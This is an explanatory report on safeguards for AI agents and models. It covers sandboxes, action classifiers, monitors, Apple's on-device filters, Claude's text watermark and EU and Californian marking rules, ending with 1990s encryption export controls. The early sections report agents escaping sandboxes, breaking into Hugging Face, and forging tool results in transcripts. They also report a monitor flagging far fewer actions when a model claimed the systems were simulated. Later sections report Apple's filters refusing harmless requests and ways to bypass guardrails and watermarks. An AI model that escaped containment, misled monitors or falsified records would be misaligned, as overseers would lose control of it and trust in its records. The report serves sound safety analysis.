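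The sandboxes failed in both companies' tests, Anthropic's through a configuration error and OpenAI's through a shared service. OpenAI has since put its high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that one failure shouldn't let an agent out.

Asking a person to confirm every action would make an agent much less useful, so developers use a second model to decide which actions need attention. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks any action that the user hasn't already allowed, and asks the user after three denials in a row. In Anthropic's test on the break-ins, the classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, probably enough to prevent most of the harm. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because they resembled an ordinary hacking exercise, which it had instructions to allow, and a human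 reviewer might have made the same mistake.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that the organisation deploying an agent should have the final decision on important actions, because it knows its own contracts and legal duties and bears the consequences. The model's developer would still limit dangerous abilities. This division makes sense for a bank transfer or a change to customer records, where the developer lacks the context to judge. But Wang bases the argument mainly on a comparison of governance frameworks, not on evidence that organisations review actions well. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in June, and its on-call staff still saw no need to stop the tests.

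Identifying agents helps investigators connect an action to a particular agent and helps control what that agent may do on a service. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for its package store, and stopped doing so for new research work after the July outage. But separate credentials would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents used login details that Hugging Face customers had left exposed online and would have looked like those customers to the service.

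Outside services can stop an agent without knowing which model runs it. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in and added stricter controls on its servers. The Python repository removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but by then 15 systems had installed it.

These controls, unlike a classifier on the developer's servers, can also work for an agent that runs from downloaded weights. A hospital could put such an agent in a sandbox and require a doctor's approval before it changed a prescription. A criminal would leave these protections out, so victims would have to rely on their own defences and those of the services the agent used.

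### The records that agents leave

Agents can also make oversight easier, because actions leave evidence that conversation doesn't. A host that sees a user ask for a persuasive message may never learn whether the user sent it. If an agent sends it, the tool call records the recipient and the text. Gupta and colleagues could identify unsafe calls with fixed rules but needed another model to judge whether a written reply was a refusal.

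A model's actions can also be better evidence than its explanation of them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that the systems were simulated, but about 50% when that reasoning was removed. However, the research model's tool calls alone did not trigger the monitor, which detected the harm only because the model wrote about it.

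Agents may also tamper with the record. Agents had deliberately produced false tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The false results that investigators saw were obvious trials, and agents did not manage to alter the original transcripts.

OpenAI's systems had recorded the agents' notes to one another since May, but a record can prevent harm only if someone acts on it in time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

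## Apple's on-device models

OpenAI could record what its agents wrote to one another because they ran on its own machines. Apple has no such record for its smaller language models, which run on customers' phones, tablets and computers. But it still controls much of the software on an iPhone, including the operating system and the choice of apps, so iPhones are a good test of which safeguards depend on controlling the software and which depend on controlling the machine.

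### The model and the path of a request

Apple developed its third generation of models with Google, and two of them run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. In *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee says that the larger model runs on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro models, and recent iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Other supported devices get the smaller one.

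Apple hasn't said how many bits it uses per parameter in these models. Apple (2025) described 2-bit training for the previous 3-billion-parameter model, although *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that Apple used 2 bits throughout. Three billion parameters take up 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The larger model would need 10 gigabytes at 4 bits, most of the memory on a 12-gigabyte device. Apple therefore keeps it in flash storage and loads only the parts that a request needs into memory. The model selects a set of parameters for the whole prompt and changes the set only occasionally, because flash storage is too slow to load new parameters for every token.

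Apps use the model through the Foundation Models framework, Apple's software interface for developers. For example, to summarize today's entry, a diary app passes its instructions and the entry to the framework, which checks them for harmful content. The model writes the summary on the phone's processor, and the framework checks the summary before returning it to the app. If either check fails, the app gets an error message. No part of the exchange needs a server, and all of it has to fit into about 4,000 tokens.

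Apple uses server models for harder tasks. 9to5Mac lists the new Siri and several photo-editing tools among the features that rely on them. Apple runs these models in Private Cloud Compute, which, like WhatsApp's Private Processing, prevents the host from reading the traffic. Apple reserves agentic tool use and complex reasoning for the largest one. The models on the phone are therefore much less useful to an attacker than Claude Code was to GTG-1002, and Apple loses less by not monitoring them.

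### Safeguards with and without the lock

Apple trains its models to handle sensitive topics carefully, and uses separate filters for different languages. It also relies on contracts with app developers. Its developer agreement forbids them to prompt its models in ways that they know, or should know, will produce unlawful or harmful content. A clause in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* also requires them to "maintain reasonable guardrails". Apple decides which iPhone apps to accept into its store, though a reviewer can't foresee everything users will type.

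Apple can remove an app from the store, much as a host can close an account. Its Apple Intelligence usage terms also allow it to suspend an individual's access for misuse. But Apple doesn't receive requests that stay on a phone, so it would need evidence of misuse from another source.

The comparison below is between Apple's on-device models and an open-weight model of 27 billion parameters, such as Gemma-3-27B, running on a computer whose owner can install any software. At 4 bits per parameter, the open-weight model's weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped home computer.

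| Safeguard | Apple's model on an iPhone | Open-weight model on the owner's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The owner can't normally change it | The owner can train it away |
| Input and output checks | Built into the framework | Only if the owner adds them |
| Developer terms | Apple can act against the app's developer | A licence that is hard to enforce |
| App review | Apple approves the app | None |
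| Repairs | Apple sends system updates | The owner chooses whether to install a new version |
| Logs at the provider | None for requests on the phone | None |
| Bans for misuse | Allowed by the terms but hard to apply | None |
| Live view of new attacks | None | None |

*BaseRT* (2026) describes third-party software that runs language models on the AI circuits in Apple's M5 computers. A Mac owner could therefore run Apple's model, with its filters, and an open-weight model without refusals on the same chip. The safeguards depend more on who controls the software that runs the model than on where the chip is.

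iPhone apps can avoid the safety controls on Apple's built-in model, and Apple itself provides some of the ways to do so. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026) describes Core AI, which lets developers run their own models on the device. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer whose personal journal had set off Apple's filter considered switching to a downloaded model whenever that happened. An app using its own model would bypass Apple's refusals and filters, and the only remaining controls would be Apple's developer terms and app review.

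Apple has also let developers adjust its model for a particular task by training an adapter, a small add-on to the model. Its agreement for companies' internal apps limits adapters to permitted purposes (Apple, 2025). Developers must keep an adapter compatible with the current model, or their app may stop working with the current operating system. Apple can therefore make old adapters obsolete by updating the model.

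### The claim that local models escape control

Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *Local AI Governance* that AI on personal machines escapes technical safeguards because users control the code, and escapes the law because regulators can't see what happens on a private computer. Sokhansanj cites researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Others needed only 100 examples and an hour on one consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model comply with almost every unsafe request it had refused.

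Sokhansanj also ran informal tests on a MacBook Pro. Hosted models consistently refused to write election disinformation, except Mistral's, which would write it about American elections. Local models generally wrote it. But the local models, like the hosted ones, generally refused to write violent political content, apart from a version of Qwen3-8B retrained to remove its refusals. Moving a model to a laptop therefore didn't by itself remove its refusals. The local and hosted models also differed in other ways, such as size, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the difference in disinformation came from where the models ran.

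Sokhansanj uses "local AI" to mean open models on machines that users control. The technical argument is sound for those models, but it doesn't apply to Apple's model on a locked phone, because the owner can't easily change the code. Ansari similarly observes that controls on the surrounding platform can remain in place after someone retrains a model.

The legal argument only partly applies to the phone. Authorities can't watch what someone asks a model on an iPhone without monitoring the phone itself, which Sokhansanj rightly calls a violation of individual rights. But they know that Apple makes the model, so a government can order Apple to change its filters or store rules, and Apple can send the change to millions of phones. The government has no comparable party to approach when an anonymous developer puts a retrained model online.

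### How well the built-in checks work

The security company CyCraft tested Apple's model in June 2025. Its *A First Look* reports that the safeguards blocked most attacks, although a few produced output that might help an attacker. Researchers from RSAC later bypassed the safeguards with a high success rate, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*.

The checks also block harmless requests. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) reports that the model Apple offers to app developers refused 57 of 310 requests (18.4%) to summarise harmless texts, including emails and news articles. Three open-weight models of similar size refused none. The researchers did not record which version of the operating system they used, so the figure may describe an earlier model than the current one.

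Pandey and colleagues found that Apple's more permissive filter setting changed the outcome for only one text. However, they asked for replies in a fixed format by default, and an app developer writes in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that the setting doesn't apply to such requests. The setting may therefore not have applied in their test, in which case the result is weak evidence about the filters.

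Developers have reported stranger cases. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a sports app that could not get an answer about the snooker player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling* describes an app that helps people limit their use of social media. The app uses the model to check whether a user seems deeply distressed, so that it can display sources of help, but the filters often block the request and the user sees no help. People rarely post on a forum about requests that worked, so these complaints can't show how common the problem is.

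Users may also struggle to catch the model's errors by reading its replies. Pandey and colleagues asked four models 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about something that doesn't exist. Apple's model confidently answered 69% of them, compared with 7% to 26% for the other three. The researchers then used a classifier to predict which of the Apple model's confident answers were right, based on 15 features that a user can see, such as length and hedging. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

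An app developer can reduce confident answers to false-premise questions without Apple's help or a server. Pandey and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and withheld answers that disagreed. On a smaller test set, this cut the rate of such confident answers from 75% to 3%. On ordinary factual questions, accuracy among the answers given rose from 43% to 83%, but the model answered only 28% of the questions. The extra attempts also take longer and use more battery.

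### Repairs through system updates

Anthropic could repair Fable 5 for everyone at once, but Apple has to get a new model onto each device. An Apple engineer explains in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that the model changes with operating system updates, and that app developers can't keep an old version or query the phone for its model version.

Many owners take months to install a major update. In January 2025, four months after Apple released iOS 18, 68% of iPhones were using it, by Apple's count. An urgent security update may spread faster, but a phone that is switched off or offline can't receive it until it reconnects. Different phones therefore run different versions of the safeguards at the same time. In *Foundation Models*, a forum thread about the test version of iOS 27, a developer reports that the new model refused legitimate prompts in a journaling app,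 while the same app worked perfectly on iOS 26.

The filters may change on a different schedule. The developer who complained about the permissive setting found that requests that had worked a few weeks earlier began failing around the release of iOS 26.5. The change may have come with the update or separately.

Apple may also take longer to learn that a repair is needed. Without logs, it depends on its own testing and on reports from others. Its staff ask developers on the forum to send in examples of false alarms. Developers have good reason to do so, but an attacker who finds a way past the filters is unlikely to report it.

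### The 2021 plan to scan photos

Apple once planned to move some monitoring onto the phone. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Such checks on a user's own device are known as client-side scanning. Other companies already looked for these images on their servers. Apple's technical summary set out a process in five steps:

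1. The phone calculates a NeuralHash for each photo, a number that usually stays the same if somebody resizes or compresses the picture.
2. It compares this number with a list from child-safety organisations. Encryption prevents the phone and its owner from reading the list or learning whether a photo matched.
3. The phone uploads the photo with an encrypted voucher that contains the result.
4. Apple can open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account reaches a threshold, initially about 30 matches.
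5. An Apple employee checks the matches. If they are genuine, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

The scan would have let Apple see some content and link it to an account, as a host can, but only for one narrow kind of image. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. A device owner could have avoided the scan by turning off iCloud Photos.

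Child-safety groups, including the National Center and the charity Thorn, supported the plan. They argued that victims suffer again each time somebody shares the images, and that companies could find the images while protecting other users' privacy. Apple had made only 265 reports to the National Center in 2020, compared with more than 20 million from Facebook. Several cryptographers who reviewed the design for Apple also endorsed it.

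More than 90 civil society organisations asked Apple to abandon the plan. They mainly objected that a phone able to search for one list of images could search for another, and that governments would demand this. Apple promised to refuse, and said it would use only entries supplied by organisations in at least two countries. The critics replied that Apple would have to break its promise if a future law required such searches.

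Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and produced two different images to which it assigned the same number. Apple answered that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch false matches. The extraction also showed that the lock, though it can stop most owners from changing a model, doesn't keep the model secret from experts. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) argued that criminals could evade client-side scanning while everybody else would have a search tool on their phone.

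Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023 its privacy director, Erik Neuenschwander, told the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, that scanning private iCloud data would create new vulnerabilities for data thieves to exploit and could lead to demands for mass surveillance. Apple had accepted much of its critics' case. It never ran the system, so nobody knows how many offenders it would have caught or how many innocent people it would have flagged.

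In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to detect abuse images, even in encrypted messages. Critics expected companies to comply by scanning on phones. EU governments left compulsory detection out of the negotiating position they agreed in November 2025.

Apple brought back on-device checks in a milder form. Since December 2021, iPhones have been able to detect nudity in pictures that a child sends or receives in Messages, blur them and warn the child, without reporting anything to Apple. The filters on Apple's language model work in much the same way. They block text on the phone and send an error to the app, and Apple normally learns of it only if someone chooses to report it.

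## Claude's text watermark and the European marking rule

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would leave a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in the text it writes. Apple's filters work only on the device and Anthropic's classifiers only on its servers, but a watermark can still be detected after the text has left the developer's control. However, the developer controls the software that adds the watermark only while the developer runs the model.

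### The European rule and its dates

Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to the legal text in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the duty doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially change what the user put in.

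The Act doesn't prescribe a marking technique, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does. Six independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published the final version on 10 June 2026. It describes signing as voluntary, but a company that signs has a simpler way to show that it complies with the law. A company that doesn't sign must still mark its output and convince the authorities that its own method is good enough.

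AI systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply with the marking rule immediately. Providers of earlier systems had until 2 December, because EU lawmakers added a four-month transition shortly before the rule took effect. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that a fact-checker with a suspicious picture doesn't have to try every company's detector in turn. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), companies can adopt a common access method that sends each query to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content, run a shared detector, or use an equally good alternative.

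Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka questioned this because a company can switch such a watermark on for some users without retraining the model. A reader replied that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up, and that an American customer's text may well be published in Europe. Raschka objected that the law then holds a manufacturer responsible for what an exporter does. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in June, when it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals and switched Fable 5 off for everyone.

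### Compliance in December 2026

In early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 Claude models in its table, including those released before August. Most are also watermarked when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. An earlier version of the table showed several older models without text watermarks, so Anthropic filled these gaps around the time of the deadline.

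On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the software chooses among likely words. Business customers often adjust these settings, for example to make answers more varied. A customer can therefore weaken the watermark even though Anthropic runs the model.

Most readers can't check a text for Claude's mark. Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview, to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that have to check their own output. The Code allows this, and the law firm PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that signatories restrict less reliable detectors, including those for plain text, to specialists. A public detector would help teachers and editors, but some would treat an uncertain result as proof.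 It would also let people hide a text's origin by revising it until the detector found nothing.

Other companies are harder to assess. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, as Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* points out, although Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* calls Anthropic the first major AI lab to implement the requirement. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek or Apple. Signing is a promise and doesn't show whether a company's marks work, and a company that hasn't signed may still comply.

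### How the mark gets into the text

A language model often has several equally good ways to continue a sentence. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally, a random number determines which word the model uses. A watermark replaces that random number with one that anyone with a secret key can recalculate later.

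Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method repeats these steps for every token:

1. The model gives each possible next token a probability, based on the text so far.
2. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens to produce a seed, the starting point for a random-number generator. The same key and tokens always produce the same seed.
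3. The generator uses the seed to give each possible token a score. In a simple version the score is 0 or 1, with equal chances.
4. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the higher score wins, and chance decides a tie.
5. The winners meet in further rounds with new scores until one candidate is left. The software adds it to the text.

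A detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It calculates each token's score from the key and the preceding tokens, then averages the scores. In unmarked text, high and low scores occur about equally often. Marked text has more high scores because the software was more likely to choose high-scoring candidates.

A word's score depends on the key and the preceding words, so "grey" may score higher than "overcast" in one sentence and lower in the next. The software draws its candidates from words the model was already likely to use, so the method doesn't introduce strange synonyms. Google DeepMind marked some of Gemini's responses, compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked text, and found no significant difference in quality.

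Claude's mark can only show that Claude was probably involved in producing a text, which could mean that Claude translated or heavily edited somebody else's writing. It doesn't identify the user, the organisation or the conversation. If the detector finds no mark, the text may still come from another company's model, or from Claude after somebody has rewritten it.

### How much text a detector needs

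A simplified version with one round shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose the software draws two different words, each with a score of 0 or 1. The winner has a score of 0 only if both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time:

average score of a marked choice = 1 − (½ × ½) = 0.75

An unmarked choice averages 0.5. A short unmarked text can also score well above 0.5 by luck, so the detector has to compare the difference with the normal variation between unmarked texts. For *n* words, the standard deviation of the average is

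0.5 ÷ √*n*

Over 200 words, the standard deviation is about 0.035. Marked text averages 0.25 more than unmarked text, a difference of about 7 standard deviations, which is almost impossible by chance. Over 20 words, the standard deviation is 0.11, so the same difference is only 2.2 standard deviations.

This assumes that every word is a free choice. Often the model has only one reasonable option, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Both candidates are then nearly always the same word, so the key has no influence and the score averages 0.5. If *f* is the share of words that are free choices, the formula becomes

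distance in standard deviations = 0.5 × *f* × √*n*

Much of a computer program has to be exact, so suppose only one word in ten is free to vary. The average over 200 words is then 0.525, just 0.7 standard deviations above unmarked text.

| Text | Free choices | Distance from unmarked text | Chance that an unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, all free | 200 | 7.1 standard deviations | Less than 1 in a trillion |
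| 20 words, all free | 20 | 2.2 | About 1 in 50 |
| 200 words, one in ten free | 20 | 0.7 | About 1 in 4 |
| 2,000 words, one in ten free | 200 | 2.2 | About 1 in 75 |

The second and third texts have the same number of free choices, but the third is harder to detect because its 180 fixed words add random variation without adding evidence. A better detector could give the fixed words less weight, though it would first have to estimate which words were fixed. Without that weighting, the program would need 20,000 words to provide as much evidence as 200 words of completely free prose.

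Real systems get more evidence from each word choice than this example does by running more rounds, but they also lose some because few words in ordinary prose can be chosen completely freely. Even when "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the software draws the same word twice half the time, which lowers the average score from 0.75 to 0.625.

A score good enough for research may be unfair to use against an individual. If a university accepted a score of 2.2 standard deviations as proof and checked 1,000 essays that students had written themselves, it would wrongly accuse about 13 students.

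### Agents that write code and take actions

Anthropic acknowledges that code generally carries less of the watermark than prose. The mark can still appear in comments and wherever else the wording is arbitrary. The figure of one word in ten is only an illustration, and the real share will vary with the programming language and the task. In experiments where another model added a watermark by rewriting finished text, most methods also worked well on books but poorly on code.

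Claude Code's output is marked too, but much of what an agent does leaves no text to examine. If it deletes a file or transfers money, the evidence is in a log. A command that copies a database contains a few names and addresses, nearly all fixed by the task, which leaves little room for a watermark. Article 50(2) covers audio, images, video and text, so it doesn't require a mark on an action.

The experts who drafted the Code recognised part of this problem. In December 2025, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) included a request for advice on marking software code and on whether its measures suited agents. In March 2026, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) no longer listed either topic among its open questions.

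A watermark would therefore have done little to stop GTG-1002, the group that used Claude to break into networks. It might have helped investigators afterwards, because Claude's mark in a long report or a heavily commented program would be strong evidence that the attacker had used Claude. But investigators could trace the mark only to Anthropic, which would need its own logs to find the account.

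The mark is more useful against propaganda and fake reviews, because these are mainly prose. Short posts are still a problem, because each one may contain too little text to detect the mark. If an influence operation publishes thousands of them, an investigator who knows that they come from the same source could test them together.

### Who applies the mark to an open-weight model

The software applies SynthID-Text when it chooses a word, after the model has calculated the probabilities. This doesn't change the weights, so a host can add a watermark to an existing model without retraining it, as Anthropic did with its older models.

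If a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever runs the model supplies the software that chooses the words. Google has published code for its watermark, so a third-party host could add a mark to Kimi K3 even if Moonshot never planned one. A company that offers Europeans a chatbot built on K3 has to mark the output, and can do so because it controls the software. Someone who runs the model privately to produce propaganda can leave the watermark out.

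Hosts have less reason to avoid watermarks than to avoid safety classifiers. According to Anthropic, the mark has a negligible effect on speed, uses no extra tokens and doesn't make the model more expensive to run. It also never blocks an honest customer's request. But customers who want unmarked text can choose another host or download the weights, and they are the most likely to be hiding something.

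A locked-down phone is an intermediate case. Apple controls the software that chooses words on an iPhone, so it could watermark text there without a server. But the phone would have to hold the key or something derived from it, and the extraction of NeuralHash in 2021 showed that experts can get at software hidden on a phone. Anyone who obtained the key could detect the mark and also add it to human writing.

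### Marks trained into the weights

Researchers have tried to put the mark into the model's weights, so that it appears whichever software chooses the words. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues trained a model to copy the behaviour of another model whose output carried an ordinary watermark. The trained model produced detectable marks without special software. It needed many more examples to learn the kinds of watermark that hardly affect the text, and it lost the mark when the researchers trained it further on normal text.

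*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) describes a different method, which makes small random changes to a model's parameters. These leave a pattern in the model's output that someone who knows the changes can detect. When Christ and colleagues tried to hide the pattern by adding more random changes, the detection rate fell to 50% only after the quality of the text was ruined. Their proof that the mark can't be removed depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows. The test with random changes also doesn't show whether the mark would survive retraining, which can alter a model's behaviour while keeping its writing good.

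Durability matters even if nobody is trying to remove the mark, because people routinely compress open-weight models to fit on their computers, retrain them for particular tasks or merge several into one. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) compared existing watermarking methods under these changes and concluded that the methods were not durable. Refusals have the same weakness, but anyone can discover that a model has lost its refusals by asking it a harmful question, whereas only someone with the key can tell that a watermark is gone.

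The drafters of the European Code at first wanted such marks anyway. The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that in the first draft they asked developers of open-weight models to encode marks in the weights during training, so that companies building on the models could comply more easily. All signatories that supplied models to other companies would have had to build marking techniques into them. By the second draft the drafters only encouraged this, and Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, confirms that the final Code also encourages it without requiring it.

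The main reason was that Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not to the models inside them. Bontcheva and colleagues explained in the second draft that measures going beyond the Act were now voluntary. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, responded that the draft's requirements for open-weight models needed to be stronger.

The research supports the softer version for now, because a firm duty would have required developers to use marks that their customers could accidentally destroy. A firm duty would still have helped mark text from people who download a model and use it unchanged. Under the final Code, that text is unmarked unless the developer chooses to mark it or someone later in the supply chain adds a mark.

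### Where the European rules depend on form

Article 50(2) mostly describes a result: software can recognise the output as artificial. The duty is the same for apps, websites and agents, and the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover Article 50. The Code also lets signatories use other techniques if they can show that these work equally well, so adopting a better method wouldn't require a new law. The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for the Code, will review it at least every two years.

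The Code normally requires at least two layers of marking, usually signed metadata and a watermark, but one layer is enough for a system built into a closed physical product. PLMJ adds that the product must be mainly educational and must prevent its output from leaving. A toy that tells stories aloud might qualify, but a phone or laptop wouldn't, since people can copy text out of it. The toy would presumably lose the exception if an update let it send its stories by email.

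Plain text also needs only one layer of marking, because it can't carry metadata, and text of fewer than 200 tokens needs no watermark. This threshold is based on length, which is easy to check, but detection depends on the number of free choices. In the simplified example, 100 tokens of completely free writing would be exempt even though they would be 5 standard deviations from unmarked text. A 1,000-token program with one free choice in ten would need a watermark but reach only 1.6 standard deviations. An agent that sends many short messages could also stay below the threshold in each one, however much it wrote in total.

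The rules for organisations that use AI depend less on how they get it. Article 50(4) requires them to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper has the same duty whether it uses Claude or runs an open-weight model itself. The authorities may find a breach harder to prove if the newspaper runs its own model, because the text may have no watermark.

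Slaughter and May also points out that if somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it on social media, it isn't clear how responsibility is divided between the AI provider, the platform and that person. The Code requires signatories to forbid such removal in their terms of use, but a company can do little to enforce that ban against a user it can't identify.

### Signed metadata

For files such as images, Claude uses provenance metadata, a signed note attached to the file. The metadata follows C2PA, an open standard that some camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. The software calculates a fingerprint of the file, combines it with a statement of where the file came from, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature using public information. If somebody changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches.

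This makes metadata easier to verify than a text watermark, and Anthropic offers a free public tool for checking Claude's files. Metadata can also hold more detail, and the Code recommends including the name of the system and its provider, the time, the model version and the kind of operation. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, considers C2PA the only existing technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata, although the Code doesn't name C2PA.

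But somebody who takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format may remove the note without noticing. A watermark in the picture itself is more likely to survive, so the Code combines the two. In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues described the watermark as a backup that could contain an identifier for the lost metadata.

Extra detail also reduces privacy. WITNESS warned that people disagree about which information in signed metadata counts as personal data, and that companies would handle such information inconsistently without clearer guidance. Claude's credentials contain no information that identifies the user.

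Open weights cause a different problem for signatures than for watermarks, because a developer can't release its private signing key with the weights. Anyone who had the key could sign anything in the developer's name. People who run the model themselves can sign files with their own key or leave them unsigned, so only a service the developer controls or has authorised can add the developer's valid signature.

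### California's broader list of companies

California has imposed similar duties, including on companies that don't develop AI models. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024 and covers providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. These duties don't cover text, so they don't require Claude's text watermark. AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rule.

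SB 942 also covers companies that license a system from its provider. The contract must require them to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation works when the provider can also cut off the service. A licensee that already has the weights loses its legal right to use them but can keep running the model.

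AB 853 partly addresses this by regulating the places where people get models and see their output. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer generative AI systems for download, such as Hugging Face, may not knowingly provide one that doesn't make the required disclosures. From the same date, large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines must look for provenance data in content and show users what they find, and they may not knowingly strip it out. Congress took a comparable approach in 1992, when it required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a system that restricted copying based on flags in the recording.

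A download site can check whether the software published with an image model adds a watermark, but it can't make users keep that software. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion added a watermark in a separate step after the model had made the picture, and users could skip that step. A watermark built into the model's weights would suit California's rule better, provided it survived retraining. Even then, people could get models without watermarks from foreign sites or from one another.

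AB 853 also applies to makers of cameras and other recording devices first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. They must let users record in the file which device captured it and when, and must include this information by default where technically feasible. This doesn't require cooperation from anyone who runs an AI model, because it provides evidence that a picture came from a camera instead of marking artificial ones. Billions of existing photographs have no such record, so for many years its absence won't show that a picture is fake.

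## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

The European and Californian marking rules are too new to show how well they will work with later technology. Older rules offer some evidence, especially form-bound ones, which apply to a device, a medium or a type of network rather than to what the technology does. American export controls on encryption were partly form-bound. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a book of encryption programs but treated a floppy disk with the same programs as a munition.

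### A rule made for hardware

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper can try every possible one:

number of possible keys = 2ⁿ, for a key of *n* bits

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could break one in about a month. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years. Using a longer key takes almost no extra computation.

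The American government controlled encryption exports because foreigners could use encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence. The State Department put encryption on the United States Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour. An exporter generally needed a separate licence naming the product and the customer, which took weeks or months to get. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the applications. The law didn't require officials to consider whether the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere.

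This system suited the decades after the Second World War, when few companies made encryption equipment and governments were their best customers. Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* suggests that hardly anyone outside the armed forces had a reason to use or export it, so a ban cost American companies little. But by the 1970s businesses were connecting their computers and needed encryption too. Officials tried to separate civilian products from military ones by the strength of their encryption, as they might separate hunting rifles from artillery by calibre. This didn't work, because encryption strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

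### The book and the disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The book prints source code for several strong encryption methods. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which a compiler turns into a program a computer can run. The department replied in March that it had no jurisdiction over the book. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department classified the disk as a defence article.

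Karn appealed twice within the department and lost. In its final refusal, the U.S. State Department (1995) distinguished between know-how and a working product. It controlled the disk "because it can function to encrypt communications", not because of any information on it. The files were only text, but a user could easily compile them. The munitions list defined encryption by function and covered both devices and software. The department distinguished between media because it exempted published information but did not count encryption software as information.

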